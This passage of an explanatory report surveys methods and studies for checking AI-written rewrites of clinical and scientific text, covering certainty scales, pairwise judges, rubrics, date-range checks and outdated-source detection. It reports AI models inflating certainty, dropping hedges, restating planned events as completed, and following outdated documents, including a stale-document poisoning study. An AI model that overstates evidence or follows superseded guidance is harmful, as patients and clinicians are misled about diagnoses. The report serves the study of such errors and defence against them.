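| Indeterminate | The available information doesn't settle the matter | "unclear", "equivocal" |
| Not asserted | The condition is something to check for | "rule out", "workup for" |

Du and colleagues' program pairs each cue with a target, the condition it describes. If a program attached "no" to the wrong condition in "no fluid around the lungs, but possible pneumonia", it would record pneumonia as absent. Their program splits a note into sentences, searches for cues and looks for the target on the correct side of each one. For example, "no evidence of" comes before its target, while "is indeterminate" comes after it. If one cue covers two conditions, as in "negative for PE or pneumonia" (PE is a blood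 clot in the lung), the program creates two pairs. It then uses a medical dictionary to tidy up the names of the conditions.

This process produced 9,184 pairs from 1,200 documents. Two of the researchers, who have medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and found that the program had extracted 82% of them correctly. A checker built this way would start with the wrong cue or condition in almost one case in five, but a reviewer can see exactly which words produced each result.

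The scale also has no level for a condition that the writer states as definitely present. If a rewrite mentions pneumonia without a cue, Du and colleagues count it as a definite claim. This distinguishes "possible pneumonia" from "pneumonia", but a claim whose hedge is missing from the list of cues is also counted as definite. The scale measures how firmly a writer commits to a statement, so "certain absent" sits next to "probable present". A change from "no pneumonia" to "likely pneumonia" would move only one level, although it reverses the finding. A checker would need to record separately whether the writer affirms or denies the condition.

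For the pneumonia sentences, the result depends on which version of the list the checker uses. The main table in *Possible or Definite?* lists "concerning for" as a cue for a probable condition, while the full list in its appendix has it as a cue for a possible one. If "a strong likelihood" means probable, the rewrite keeps the same level of certainty according to the table but raises it by one level according to the appendix. A program that matches only the exact words in the full list would find no hedge in the rewrite, because the list contains "likely" but not "likelihood", and would treat the diagnosis as definite.

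A language model can recognise phrases that aren't on a list, but it still has to place them on the scale. Du and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 500 pairs, 100 from each level. For each pair, the model read a short passage, quoted the words that showed how certain the writer was about the named condition, and chose a level. It chose correctly 78.4% of the time.

The model scored lowest on "possible", with an F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 67%, compared with 72% for "probable" and 95% for "certain absent". It usually identified conditions the writer had ruled out, but it often confused neighbouring degrees of doubt. This is a serious weakness in a guardian agent, which needs to catch changes such as "possible" becoming "probable".

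The researchers also gave the model several passages at once and asked it to rank them from most to least committed. It got the whole order right 86% of the time with two passages, but only 48% of the time with five. The 48% understates how well it judged individual passages, because one misplaced passage makes the whole ranking wrong. In the sets of five, it labelled 81.6% of passages correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would label all five correctly only about 36% of the time (0.816 to the power of five).

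The model was better at the most difficult distinction, between "probable" and "possible", when it processed several passages together. Its F1 score rose from 72% to 83% for "probable" and from 67% to 76% for "possible", perhaps because the other passages gave it something to compare each hedge with. The score fell slightly for the "indeterminate" and "not asserted" levels. Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the reference labels, which came from the rule-based program. The appendix lists "possible" as a cue at two different levels, so no model could match those labels just by recognising the word.

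### Scoring each text separately

A second method gives each text a certainty score between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other:

certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the original

A checker can measure a change in certainty by subtracting the original's certainty score from the rewrite's. If the original scores 0.4 and the rewrite 0.9, the difference is +0.5. A positive difference means that the rewrite sounds more certain, a negative one that it sounds less certain, and zero that the certainty stayed the same. The size of the difference shows how much the certainty changed, but the method works only if the scores are sensitive enough to detect the change.

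Belem and colleagues tested this with 400 scientific findings. They had two language models edit each finding as little as possible to produce a more certain version and a less certain one. They then scored the originals and edited versions with older classifiers based on SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Pei and Jurgens published one of these classifiers in 2021. Belem and colleagues made another by training SciBERT on certainty ratings that Wuehrl and colleagues had collected for a 2024 paper.

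The classifiers detected lost certainty much better than added certainty. Differences could range from −2 to +2, and the classifier trained on the 2024 ratings gave a median difference of −1.03 for the weakened findings but only +0.04 for the strengthened ones. Many of the originals already scored close to the maximum. In one original, the findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease. Pei and Jurgens's classifier gave this a 0.997 probability of being certain, and changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised the probability only to 0.999.

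The failure is narrower than those medians imply. The classifier scores each sentence alone, so changing "is" to "may" and changing "may" back to "is" must produce score differences of the same size. A classifier that detects the first change should also detect the second, the most obvious form of certainty inflation. It has difficulty with verbs such as "suggest", which it already treats as confident, and with hedges it doesn't recognise.

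The pneumonia sentences are an example of this. The classifier trained on the 2024 ratings gave "concerning for pneumonia" and "a strong likelihood of pneumonia" the same level of certainty. It also made the opposite error when a model rewrote a radiologist's phrase "would be difficult to exclude" as "hard to rule out", scoring the change as a large increase in certainty. Belem and colleagues chose these examples because the methods disagreed about them, so the examples show how the classifier can fail but not how often.

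Using a newer language model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, for a score between 0 and 1, the median difference was about zero, and the model often gave identical scores to sentences that differed by a word such as "strongly" or "potentially". They attribute this to the lack of a reference point, since a model given only one sentence has no fixed standard for what a score of 0.7 means.

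A model might also base its score on the text's topic instead of its hedges. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to rate the strength of claims in academic journals. The ratings were highest in the formal sciences and lowest in the humanities and social sciences. The model may have judged the wording, but it may also have used the topic as a cue. A topic-based score would be useless to a guardian agent, because a source and its rewrite have the same topic and would get the same score even if the hedges changed.

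### Asking which text sounds surer

Belem and colleagues' preferred method estimates the difference in certainty directly instead of scoring each text separately. GPT-5.4 mini compares the two texts and judges which one communicates its main finding more confidently. The texts are labelled "Text A" and "Text B", because labels such as "original" and "modified" could influence the answer. The model first explains what makes each text sound more or less certain, then chooses one of five options: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.

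The researchers ask every question twice, swapping the order of the texts the second time, because language models sometimes favour a text for its position. This model tended to examine Text B more thoroughly. If the original is Text A and the model answers "slightly B", it should answer "slightly A" after the swap. The researchers convert each pair of answers into a number from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain). If the answers agree on direction but not on size, they keep the value closer to zero. If the answers contradict each other, they count the pair as a tie.

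The researchers also define a measure for a whole set of rewrites:

distortion rate = pairs with a certainty difference other than zero ÷ all pairs

Suppose ten rewrites get the scores +2, +1, +1, −1 and six zeros. The distortion rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, with 30% becoming more certain and 10% less certain. Reporting the two directions separately is important because the average score could be zero even if every rewrite had changed in certainty.

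The rate counts slight and clear shifts equally, so it can make a model look worse than it would seem to a reader. When the researchers counted only the "clearly" answers for news-style rewrites, the rate dropped from 44–75%, depending on the model, to 4–16%. A hospital might want every slight change in a diagnosis flagged, while a newspaper might care only about the clear ones.

Treating contradictory answers as ties hides some real changes. Depending on the model and task, the answers conflicted for 7% to 18% of the rewritten scientific findings. The researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to recheck these cases. It classified about half as ties and about 15% as real changes. For the remaining third, its answers also depended on the order of the texts, which suggests that the differences were too small to judge.

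An earlier version of the method, with only three options, identified 99 of 100 deliberately weakened findings and 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened ones. It also judged 100 paraphrases that were meant to keep the same certainty, and called nine of them more certain and four less certain. At that rate, a guardian agent would wrongly flag about 90 of every 1,000 faithful sentences for inflated certainty. Asking the model to reason before answering had improved its detection of real changes but also increased these false alarms, because the model sometimes exaggerated trivial differences, such as the one between "may serve" and "could function as".

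The final version of the method scored the pneumonia sentences +2, meaning that the rewrite was clearly more certain. This seems right to an ordinary reader, since something can be concerning without being likely.

The method needs two texts that make the same claim, which are harder to get when an assistant summarises a whole document. Belem and colleagues therefore had the model match the claims or sentences in the two documents before comparing their certainty. The model could output "not applicable" when the new text contained something the source didn't, so that an invented finding wouldn't count as a change in certainty. They tested the medical version on 160 edited sentences but also used those sentences to improve the instructions, so the test doesn't independently measure its accuracy.

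### Asking about dropped hedges

A checker can also work through a fixed list of questions, called a rubric. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions for checking a summary against its source. Six concern certainty, including whether the summary leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it preserves the difference between "likely", "possible" and "certain". Others are about words such as "proves" and about hypotheses that the summary presents as established facts.

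The model answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The system averages the scores within each group of questions, and a small neural network trained on human-labelled examples uses the averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. In the published questions, a "yes" indicates a problem if the question is about missing hedges but faithfulness if it's about preserved probabilities, so the instructions must make clear which end of the scale is good.

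A rubric with only the question about missing hedges could easily miss the change in the pneumonia sentences, because the rewrite still contains a hedge. Adding the question about "likely" and "possible" should catch it, and could also show a reviewer what kind of change to look for.

Averaging scores can hide a change in certainty. If one certainty question scores 2 and the other five score 9, the average is 7.8, which doesn't look alarming. A guardian agent meant to catch lost hedges would do better to act on the lowest score or flag the low-scoring answer.

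Sheth and colleagues tested their system on news summaries in eight languages other than English. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when the same model judged summaries from a single instruction. With GPT-OSS 120B, the difference was much smaller: the system scored 74.8% and the single instruction 74.5%. The labels covered faithfulness in general, so the results don't show how much the six certainty questions contributed. Asking each group of questions separately worked slightly better than asking everything at once, but it costs more because it requires more calls to the model.

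### How far people agree about certainty

All of these methods need human judgements as a standard, and people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues recruited 138 adults in the United States, all with at least an undergraduate degree, and kept the answers of 129 after quality checks. The participants compared 240 scientific findings with a language model's rewrite of each. Each person judged 20 pairs on the same five-point scale that the model used, so each pair received about 11 ratings on average.

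Agreement between participants was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which means they disagreed only about a quarter less than they would have by answering at random. Agreement was this low even though participants had passed a screening test that required them to match the majority answer on at least four of five examples.

The researchers therefore compared GPT-5.4 mini with the average rating rather than any one person's. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two judges rank a set of items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The model scored 0.47 against the average rating, and the average participant scored 0.34 against the average of the others' ratings. Ignoring ties, this means that when the average rating shows a bigger increase in certainty for one rewrite than another, the model ranks the two the same way about 74% of the time and a typical person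 about 67% of the time. The classifier trained on the 2024 ratings scored about 0.16 lower than the model, close to a single participant's score.

Outperforming the average participant is easy when participants agree so little. The result supports using the model in place of one human rater, but it doesn't show that the model is right about any particular sentence. If a test set has only one person's label for each pair, even a perfect checker will appear to make many mistakes, and a small difference between two checkers' scores may be due to whose labels the researchers used.

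Averaging several ratings makes the standard much steadier. If we treat 0.25 as the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 11 ratings a reliability of 11 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.25), or about 0.79. But averaging can't remove a misunderstanding that most raters share, and it can hide a real split between readers who find a phrase alarming and those who find it reassuring.

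Agreement also depends on the size of the change. When three of the researchers labelled 150 of the edited findings, they agreed fairly well on those that the models had deliberately strengthened or weakened (about 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They reached only 0.22 on the findings that were meant to keep the same certainty. A test set is therefore less trustworthy for changes near the threshold for raising a flag than for large ones.

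The participants read scientific findings as educated members of the public, so their answers don't show how a radiologist would understand "concerning for pneumonia". A guardian agent for a hospital would need several ratings of each sentence from the doctors who write and read the hospital's reports.

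## How a checker detects changed dates and outdated information

In the summary of the pneumonia patient's case, the assistant gave the date of a drug change as 6 May instead of 7 May. A simple program can catch that error by comparing the two dates. Other time errors leave every date correct or don't involve a date.

| Error | Source record | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | She stopped warfarin on 12 March 2026 | She stopped warfarin on 21 March 2026 |
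| Wrong order or interval | The rash appeared two days after the first dose | The rash appeared two days before the first dose |
| Old finding presented as new | The nodule is unchanged since 2024 | The scan showed a new nodule |
| Planned event reported as done | Follow-up scan booked for 2 April | She had a follow-up scan on 2 April |
| Superseded version cited as current | Report, version 2: fracture of the right wrist (corrects "left" in version 1) | She has a fracture of the left wrist (report, version 1) |

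The last two rows follow examples in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which AI agents wrote entries for radiology records. The other rows are made up.

Reporting a plan as done changes certainty as well as time, because patients miss appointments and doctors change their minds. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checker trained on planted errors, includes a similar example in which "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew".

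### Turning time expressions into dates

Suppose a hospital writes this discharge summary on 19 March 2026:

> Admitted 14 March 2026 with a cough that began three days before admission. Finished a course of prednisolone in early March. CT on 15 March showed a small lung nodule, unchanged since 2024. Follow-up CT booked for 2 April.

On 10 April, an AI assistant summarises it:

> The patient's cough began on 11 March, and she finished prednisolone on 4 March. A CT on 15 March showed a new lung nodule, and she had a follow-up CT on 2 April.

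The checker first finds the time expressions in both the AI-written text and its source. These include dates, relative phrases such as "three days before admission", and words such as "new", "unchanged" and "booked", which place an event in time without dating it.

The checker then converts the relative phrases to calendar dates, so "three days before 14 March" becomes 11 March. The system in *CliniCIRCA* does this for psychiatric records, using the patient's date of birth, admission date and discharge date as fixed points. It tags a date as exact only if the text describing the event contains it. A date the system has to work out is tagged as approximate, and may be given only to the year if the record doesn't justify more precision. Two other tags cover undated history from before the admission and events whose timing can't be determined.

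To convert a relative date into a calendar date, a checker needs the correct reference date. "Yesterday" in a note from 15 March means 14 March, but if a doctor copies the sentence into a note two days later, a checker that uses the new note's date will get 16 March. For a patient admitted on 14 March, "hospital day 3" is 16 March if the day of admission is day 1, but 17 March if it is day 0. Even a full date can be ambiguous, since 03/04/2026 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

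Next, the checker matches each date to the event it describes. For example, the source sentence "She stopped warfarin after a bleed on 9 March" gives the date of the bleed but not the date she stopped the drug. A rule that looks for the date anywhere in the source, like the one ProvenanceGuard applies to dates and doses, would wrongly accept "She stopped warfarin on 9 March".

### Comparing a vague date with an exact one

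The source and the summary often differ in precision, so testing whether two dates are equal isn't enough. One solution is to treat every date as a range. "11 March" is a range of one day, and a checker might treat "early March" as 1 to 10 March. It can then apply three rules:

- The source supports the claim if the claim's range covers the whole of the source's range.
- The source contradicts the claim if the two ranges don't overlap.
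- The claim is unverifiable if the ranges overlap but the source also allows dates outside the claim's range.

| Event | Source record | AI-written summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough began | 11 March | 11 March | Supported |
| Finished prednisolone | 1–10 March | 4 March | Unverifiable |
| Nodule appeared | 2024 or earlier | New on 15 March 2026 | Contradicted |
| Follow-up CT | Planned for 2 April | Done on 2 April | Unverifiable |

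The record gives the prednisolone date as "early March", but the assistant wrote "4 March". That date may be right, but nine other days would also fit the record. If the assistant had written "in March", the source would have supported the claim, while "20 March" would have contradicted it. Replacing "early March" with "4 March" resembles dropping a hedge, because the new version is more specific than the evidence.

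A checker can also represent the interval between two events as a range. If the patient finished prednisolone between 1 and 10 March and entered hospital on 14 March, the gap was between 4 and 13 days. The record therefore supports "less than two weeks before admission", but not "a week before admission".

A vague range such as "early March" has no exact cutoff, so a sensible checker would call a date near its edge, such as 11 March, unverifiable instead of contradicted. *CliniCIRCA*'s rules would tag the date of the cough as approximate, because the record gives it only relative to the admission date. Patients also often remember only roughly when an illness began, so "around 11 March" would be a safer summary.

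A checker needs to check an event's status as well as compare dates. In the follow-up CT example, the source and the summary both give 2 April. The scan may well have taken place by 10 April, but a document written on 19 March can't show that it did.

### What fixed rules can check

Once a system has stored each event with its date, status and source, fixed rules can perform many of the checks, such as comparing date ranges, calculating intervals and rejecting a claim that an event took place after the date of the document cited for it. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) includes a rule that if a summary puts one event before another, the patient's record must show them in the same order.

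The agents in Eminovic and colleagues' simulation had to submit structured statements, with separate fields for the time reference and the cited sources, so fixed rules could check them without interpreting prose. One rule rejects a statement that cites an old version of a document, unless the agent has marked the statement as historical. Another requires a documented event behind every claim that something happened, so an appointment confirmation can't support "examination performed". The event must also concern the same examination as the claim, so a note that someone telephoned the results of yesterday's X-ray can't support a claim that today's CT has been reported.

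Most AI-written summaries are ordinary prose, so a language model would have to fill in those fields first. If the model recorded a scan "booked for 2 April" as completed, the mistake would pass the rules.

Rules can also check claims about change over time. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on patients' risk of diabetes. For each measurement, such as fasting glucose, a program compares the earliest and latest values from the past year. It ignores differences small enough to be noise and labels the trend as stable, rising or improving, or marks the data as insufficient. A separate check flags any report that describes a different trend. The rule is easy to audit, but it misses changes between the two values. If a patient's glucose rose sharply and then returned to its starting point, the label would still be "stable".

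A checker usually needs a language model to decide whether the word "new" is justified. The word can mean that a finding has appeared since the last scan, or that nobody had noticed it before. If the radiologist compares the scan with an earlier one, the comparison shows which meaning applies. Often there is no earlier scan, and the checker has to assess how well the other documents support the word.

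Eminovic and colleagues gave their language-model checker conventions for judging claims about time. If the referring doctor writes that a finding is already known, that supports calling it "pre-existing" but not "stable", because the finding may have grown. In one scenario, a scan shows bleeding inside the skull, and another document mentions a fall about three weeks earlier. The fall suggests when the bleeding began but doesn't establish it, so an agent shouldn't record the bleeding as three weeks old. A rule that compares dates would miss this error because the fall did happen about three weeks earlier. The simulation's main results combine time errors with other kinds, such as findings recorded on the wrong side of the body.

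### When the source itself is out of date

Suppose a clinic letter from March 2025 contains the sentence "She takes warfarin", and the patient stops the drug on 12 March 2026. In April 2026 an assistant cites the letter and repeats the sentence. A checker that has only the text of the letter will accept the claim, even if it uses a more capable language model, because nothing in the text shows that she stopped taking the drug.

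If the checker had the letter's date, it could narrow the claim to "She was taking warfarin in March 2025", which the letter supports. It would also need the later record to report that she has stopped.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, show how easily an outdated document can mislead an assistant. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or documentation had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They then took questions that a model answered correctly without documents and added one outdated document. In one test, this made a Qwen model wrong on 37% of the questions and a Llama model wrong on 30%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. An assistant that answers from a company's files probably has such an instruction. Its outdated answers would also pass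 a faithfulness check against the document that misled it.

Models may not recognize outdated guidance from dates alone. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old guidance twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The guidance was still valid on the first date but not on the second. When the models had only the dates, their answers changed little. When the researchers also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a table. The two smaller models improved less.

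It is partly understandable that the models ignored the dates, because guidance from 2019 may still apply in 2026, and its age alone doesn't show whether it has been replaced. A guardian agent therefore needs a record of when each document stopped applying and what replaced it. Ahmed and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised a document as outdated and followed it anyway, which is a reason to have a fixed rule act on the version record instead of only showing the record to a language model.

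Ordinary search is a poor substitute for such a record, partly because two versions of a document can look almost the same. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the limit, so a search by meaning can't identify the current one.

A document that replaces another can also look unrelated to it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a search for a software vulnerability in a collection of 2,300 documents. The search found the original warning, but the note announcing the fix ranked 420th because it described a software release in different words. The system wrongly concluded that the flaw was still unfixed, and a checker that ran the same search would have confirmed the error.

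Preferring recent documents is a partial remedy. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search that ranked documents by both relevance and date, and it reduced the share of answers spoiled by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking. The newest document can also be the wrong one. *VersionRAG* (2025) points out that a company may release a fix for version 1 of a program after it has released version 2, so the order of versions can differ from the order of dates. A user who asks about version 1 needs the documentation for that version. *VersionRAG* filters documents by version before searching them, which raised the scores of ordinary search by 21 to 47 points.

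Some systems hide old versions of documents. The one in *ContextNest* (2026), for example, returns only documents marked as published. This suits an assistant, but a checker should keep the old versions too. If the assistant has cited version 1 of a report, a checker without version 1 can only report that it can't find the source. With both versions, it can report that the claim matches version 1 and that version 2 has corrected it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) traced 37 of a checker's 606 flags to mismatches between guideline versions. In cases like these, identifying the version mismatch would be more useful than flagging the claim as "unsupported".

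### How many time errors checkers catch

No recent study appears to have planted changed dates and tenses in AI-written text and reported how many of each a checker catches. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested programs that extract dates and the order of events from medical notes, but extraction is only part of what a checker must do. The more recent studies either are very small or mix time errors with other kinds of errors.

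Shueh and colleagues planted three false trends in diabetes reports, such as a claim that stable glucose was rising. Their rule caught all three and flagged none of three correct reports. Three cases are too few to show much about the rule's reliability, because a rule that caught only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

Bai and colleagues' test is larger, with 519 texts that people had verified. Three of its error categories include time errors. The first covers wrong relations between things and forecasts restated as facts. The second covers wrong circumstances, such as time or place, and the third covers reversals of order or cause. The table shows how often each model named the right category when it had no worked example to follow:

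| Model | Wrong relation, or forecast stated as fact | Wrong circumstance | Reversed order or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 45% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 62% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 59% | 27% |
| InFi-Checker (Llama version) | 95% | 79% | 87% |

The general models' low scores in the last column may greatly understate how many of these errors they detected, because a model that noticed a reversed order but put it in another category would count as wrong. The percentages also imply that each of the last two categories had only about 30 examples. InFi-Checker, the researchers' own model, had the advantage of training on errors made in the same way. When another model generated the planted errors, InFi-Checker's average accuracy across all categories fell from 91% to 81%. The results suggest that training on reversed events helps a checker recognise them, but they don't distinguish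 errors in "before" and "after" from errors in "cause" and "effect".

*LongNovel* (2026) used language models to plant eight types of error in summaries of novels, including time errors, which swap the order of two events. On the longest texts, of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83% and GPT-5.2 reached 74%. Those scores cover all eight types together, so a checker could do well overall and still often miss swapped events.

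*CliniCIRCA* has the best evidence that dating events is a separate and harder skill than reporting them. An AI judge rated the timelines that 11 models extracted from 52 discharge summaries. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, scored 4.98 out of 5 both for including the relevant events and for preserving their meaning, but only 2.67 for dating them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 4.83 for dates. In another test, five open models only had to date events from a list. The best reached an F1 score of 0.80 against labels that clinicians had checked.

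The AI judge also had difficulty assessing dates. When it reviewed summaries written from the corrected timelines, it flagged 262 errors of faithfulness or timing, but human reviewers upheld only 39, a precision of 15%. The researchers found that it was particularly unreliable at judging how precise a date should be, which is the difficulty with "early March".

A language model can also use its general knowledge to spot impossible dates. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was right more than 90% of the time when identifying events that couldn't have happened because something involved didn't exist yet. That ability would help a guardian agent catch a prescription dated before the drug was invented, but not a drug change dated 6 May instead of 7 May, since both dates are possible and only the clinic letter shows which is right.

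## Rewriting experiments: how often AI assistants change certainty

The usefulness of a certainty checker depends partly on how often AI assistants change certainty. Two studies from June 2026 measured this. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and Du and colleagues had them summarise and simplify hospital documents. Both found frequent changes, mostly towards greater certainty, but the rates depend heavily on the task, the model and the method of counting.

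### Rewriting single sentences

Belem and colleagues used 397 scientific findings, each one sentence long, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might, and the radiology sentences in simple language for a patient. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its original. The table shows how often it found a change in certainty, in either direction:

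| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

News style had the highest rates. One original begins "These studies provide evidence that" and describes a treatment that could make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude's version begins "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini's is almost the same. GPT-5.4 nano, which had the lowest rate, kept "provide evidence that".

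Most of the changes were slight, and some were probably false alarms. The judge's earlier false-alarm rate was 13%, which is too low to explain rates of 60% or 75% but about as high as the lowest figure in the table.

Radiology sentences changed less often than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that models reuse familiar, more confident phrasings for general scientific claims because their training data contains many such claims, but it contains nothing about a particular patient's X-ray. The instructions also differed. For scientific paraphrases, the models had to avoid copying phrases from the original, which discouraged them from keeping its hedges. The radiology paraphrases had no such rule, and the instructions for simple language told the models to preserve all clinical information. The prompts may therefore explain more of the gap than the subject does.

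### The direction of the changes

For scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. For radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 nano increased certainty three times as often as it decreased it, and Llama was the only model that decreased certainty more often than it increased it.

The judge's own errors could explain some of this imbalance, because most of its false alarms were for increased certainty. A second measure makes that less of a worry. Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with the classifier trained on the 2024 certainty ratings, which is better at detecting lost certainty than added certainty and so should understate inflation. It found fewer changes overall, but still found more increases than decreases for every model on every task, except for GPT-5.4 nano's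 scientific paraphrases. It even reversed the result for Llama's radiology paraphrases, with increases in 11.8% and decreases in 1.2%. (The researchers had also used this classifier to select the radiology sentences, so it isn't a fully independent check there.)

Hedged sentences have more room to become firmer, which could also produce an imbalance. To test this, the researchers ranked the originals by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, while the models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The two groups were the same size, so a lack of room at either end of the scale doesn't explain the difference. Llama was again an exception, weakening confident sentences at least as often as it strengthened hedged ones.

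Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already confident. For example, Gemini changed "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact" to a sentence beginning "Our analysis proves". A checker that examined only sentences hedged in the original would miss these changes.

### Repeated paraphrasing

A hospital might use AI to summarise a report and later to turn the summary into a letter. To imitate this repeated rewriting, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original.

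Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first paraphrase, but certainty in radiology sentences kept rising. Claude's first paraphrase was more certain than the original in 20% of cases, and its fifth in 40%. The share of cases where certainty fell stayed below 15% for every model except Llama, so later paraphrases didn't cancel out the earlier increases. In one chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that "are suggested by" the scan, and then infiltration that "is evidenced by" it.

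The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges as the scientific findings (4.84 per 100 words versus 1.54), so the models had more hedges to remove. Belem and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but haven't tested it. They also don't know whether a chain of human writers would do the same as the models.

### Whole documents

The rates were much lower when models rewrote whole documents. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts or summarise them in one sentence, and paraphrase or simplify the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts and in 2% to 5% of the matched sentences from the reports. Increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases in the abstracts, and 0.9 to 4.6 times as common in the reports.

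Part of the drop comes from what the researchers counted. For the single-sentence test, they chose half the radiology sentences for sounding uncertain. A full findings section is mostly plain description that contains no hedge to remove, such as "The right lung is clear". The document rates also cover only statements that appear in both texts, so they exclude any hedged claim that a summary leaves out.

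A low rate per sentence can still affect many documents. Findings sections in this collection average about six sentences. If 2% to 5% of sentences changed independently, 11% to 26% of six-sentence reports would contain at least one change.

These figures are less reliable than the sentence-level ones because the judge first has to match statements across the two documents, and no one has compared its verdicts with independent human ratings. The researchers had a small test set for the medical version but none for the abstracts.

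### Summaries and patient versions of hospital documents

Du and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B on 1,200 clinical documents. Each model wrote a short summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The researchers checked 9,184 pairs of a condition and its certainty cue. For each pair, they searched the new text for the condition and, if they found it, compared its certainty with the original.

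They ran each task twice, the second time with added instructions to stay faithful to the source. The table gives the range across the three models. Rows after the first cover only the conditions that were still in the text.

| Result | Summary | Summary, extra instructions | Patient version | Patient version, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition still in the text | 50–55% | 59–68% | 33–48% | 37–51% |
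| Same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% | 34–39% | 43–48% |
| Cue gone, condition stated as definite | 38–42% | 24–29% | 43–45% | 34–40% |
| More certain, but not definite | 5–6% | 4–5% | 4% | 4% |
| Less certain | 2% | 2% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

Without the extra instructions, the models preserved the level of certainty less than half the time, and about two in five of the remaining conditions lost their cue entirely. The omissions are also striking, although a short summary has to leave some things out. Some conditions counted as missing may also have been reworded, such as "a lung infection" for "pneumonia", which the search could miss.

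The two-in-five figure probably overstates how often hedges disappear. About a third of the cues deny a condition, as in "no evidence of pneumonia". Losing one of those would reverse the meaning rather than drop a hedge, and the study doesn't report the two errors separately. The program also counts a condition as definite if its hedge isn't on the list of cues. These mistakes always count as added certainty, so they exaggerate both the rate and the imbalance. The categories also don't add up to 100%, leaving out 8% to 16% of the remaining conditions in the runs without extra instructions.

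Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so their results can be roughly compared. Belem and colleagues' judge rated 20% of Claude's radiology paraphrases as more certain than the originals. Du and colleagues' program found no cue for 42% to 45% of the conditions that Claude kept. Du and colleagues' task was harder, with longer documents and a cue in every pair, but the large gap also suggests that their program overcounts missing cues.

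### Instructions to preserve certainty

Du and colleagues also tested extra instructions to preserve uncertainty, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". These instructions raised the share of conditions that kept the same level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, with larger gains for summaries than for patient versions, but the highest share was still only 63%. In the patient versions, about a third or more of conditions still lost their uncertainty cue, and patients are the readers least able to check a diagnosis themselves.

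Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their scientific prompts, one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, changes in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

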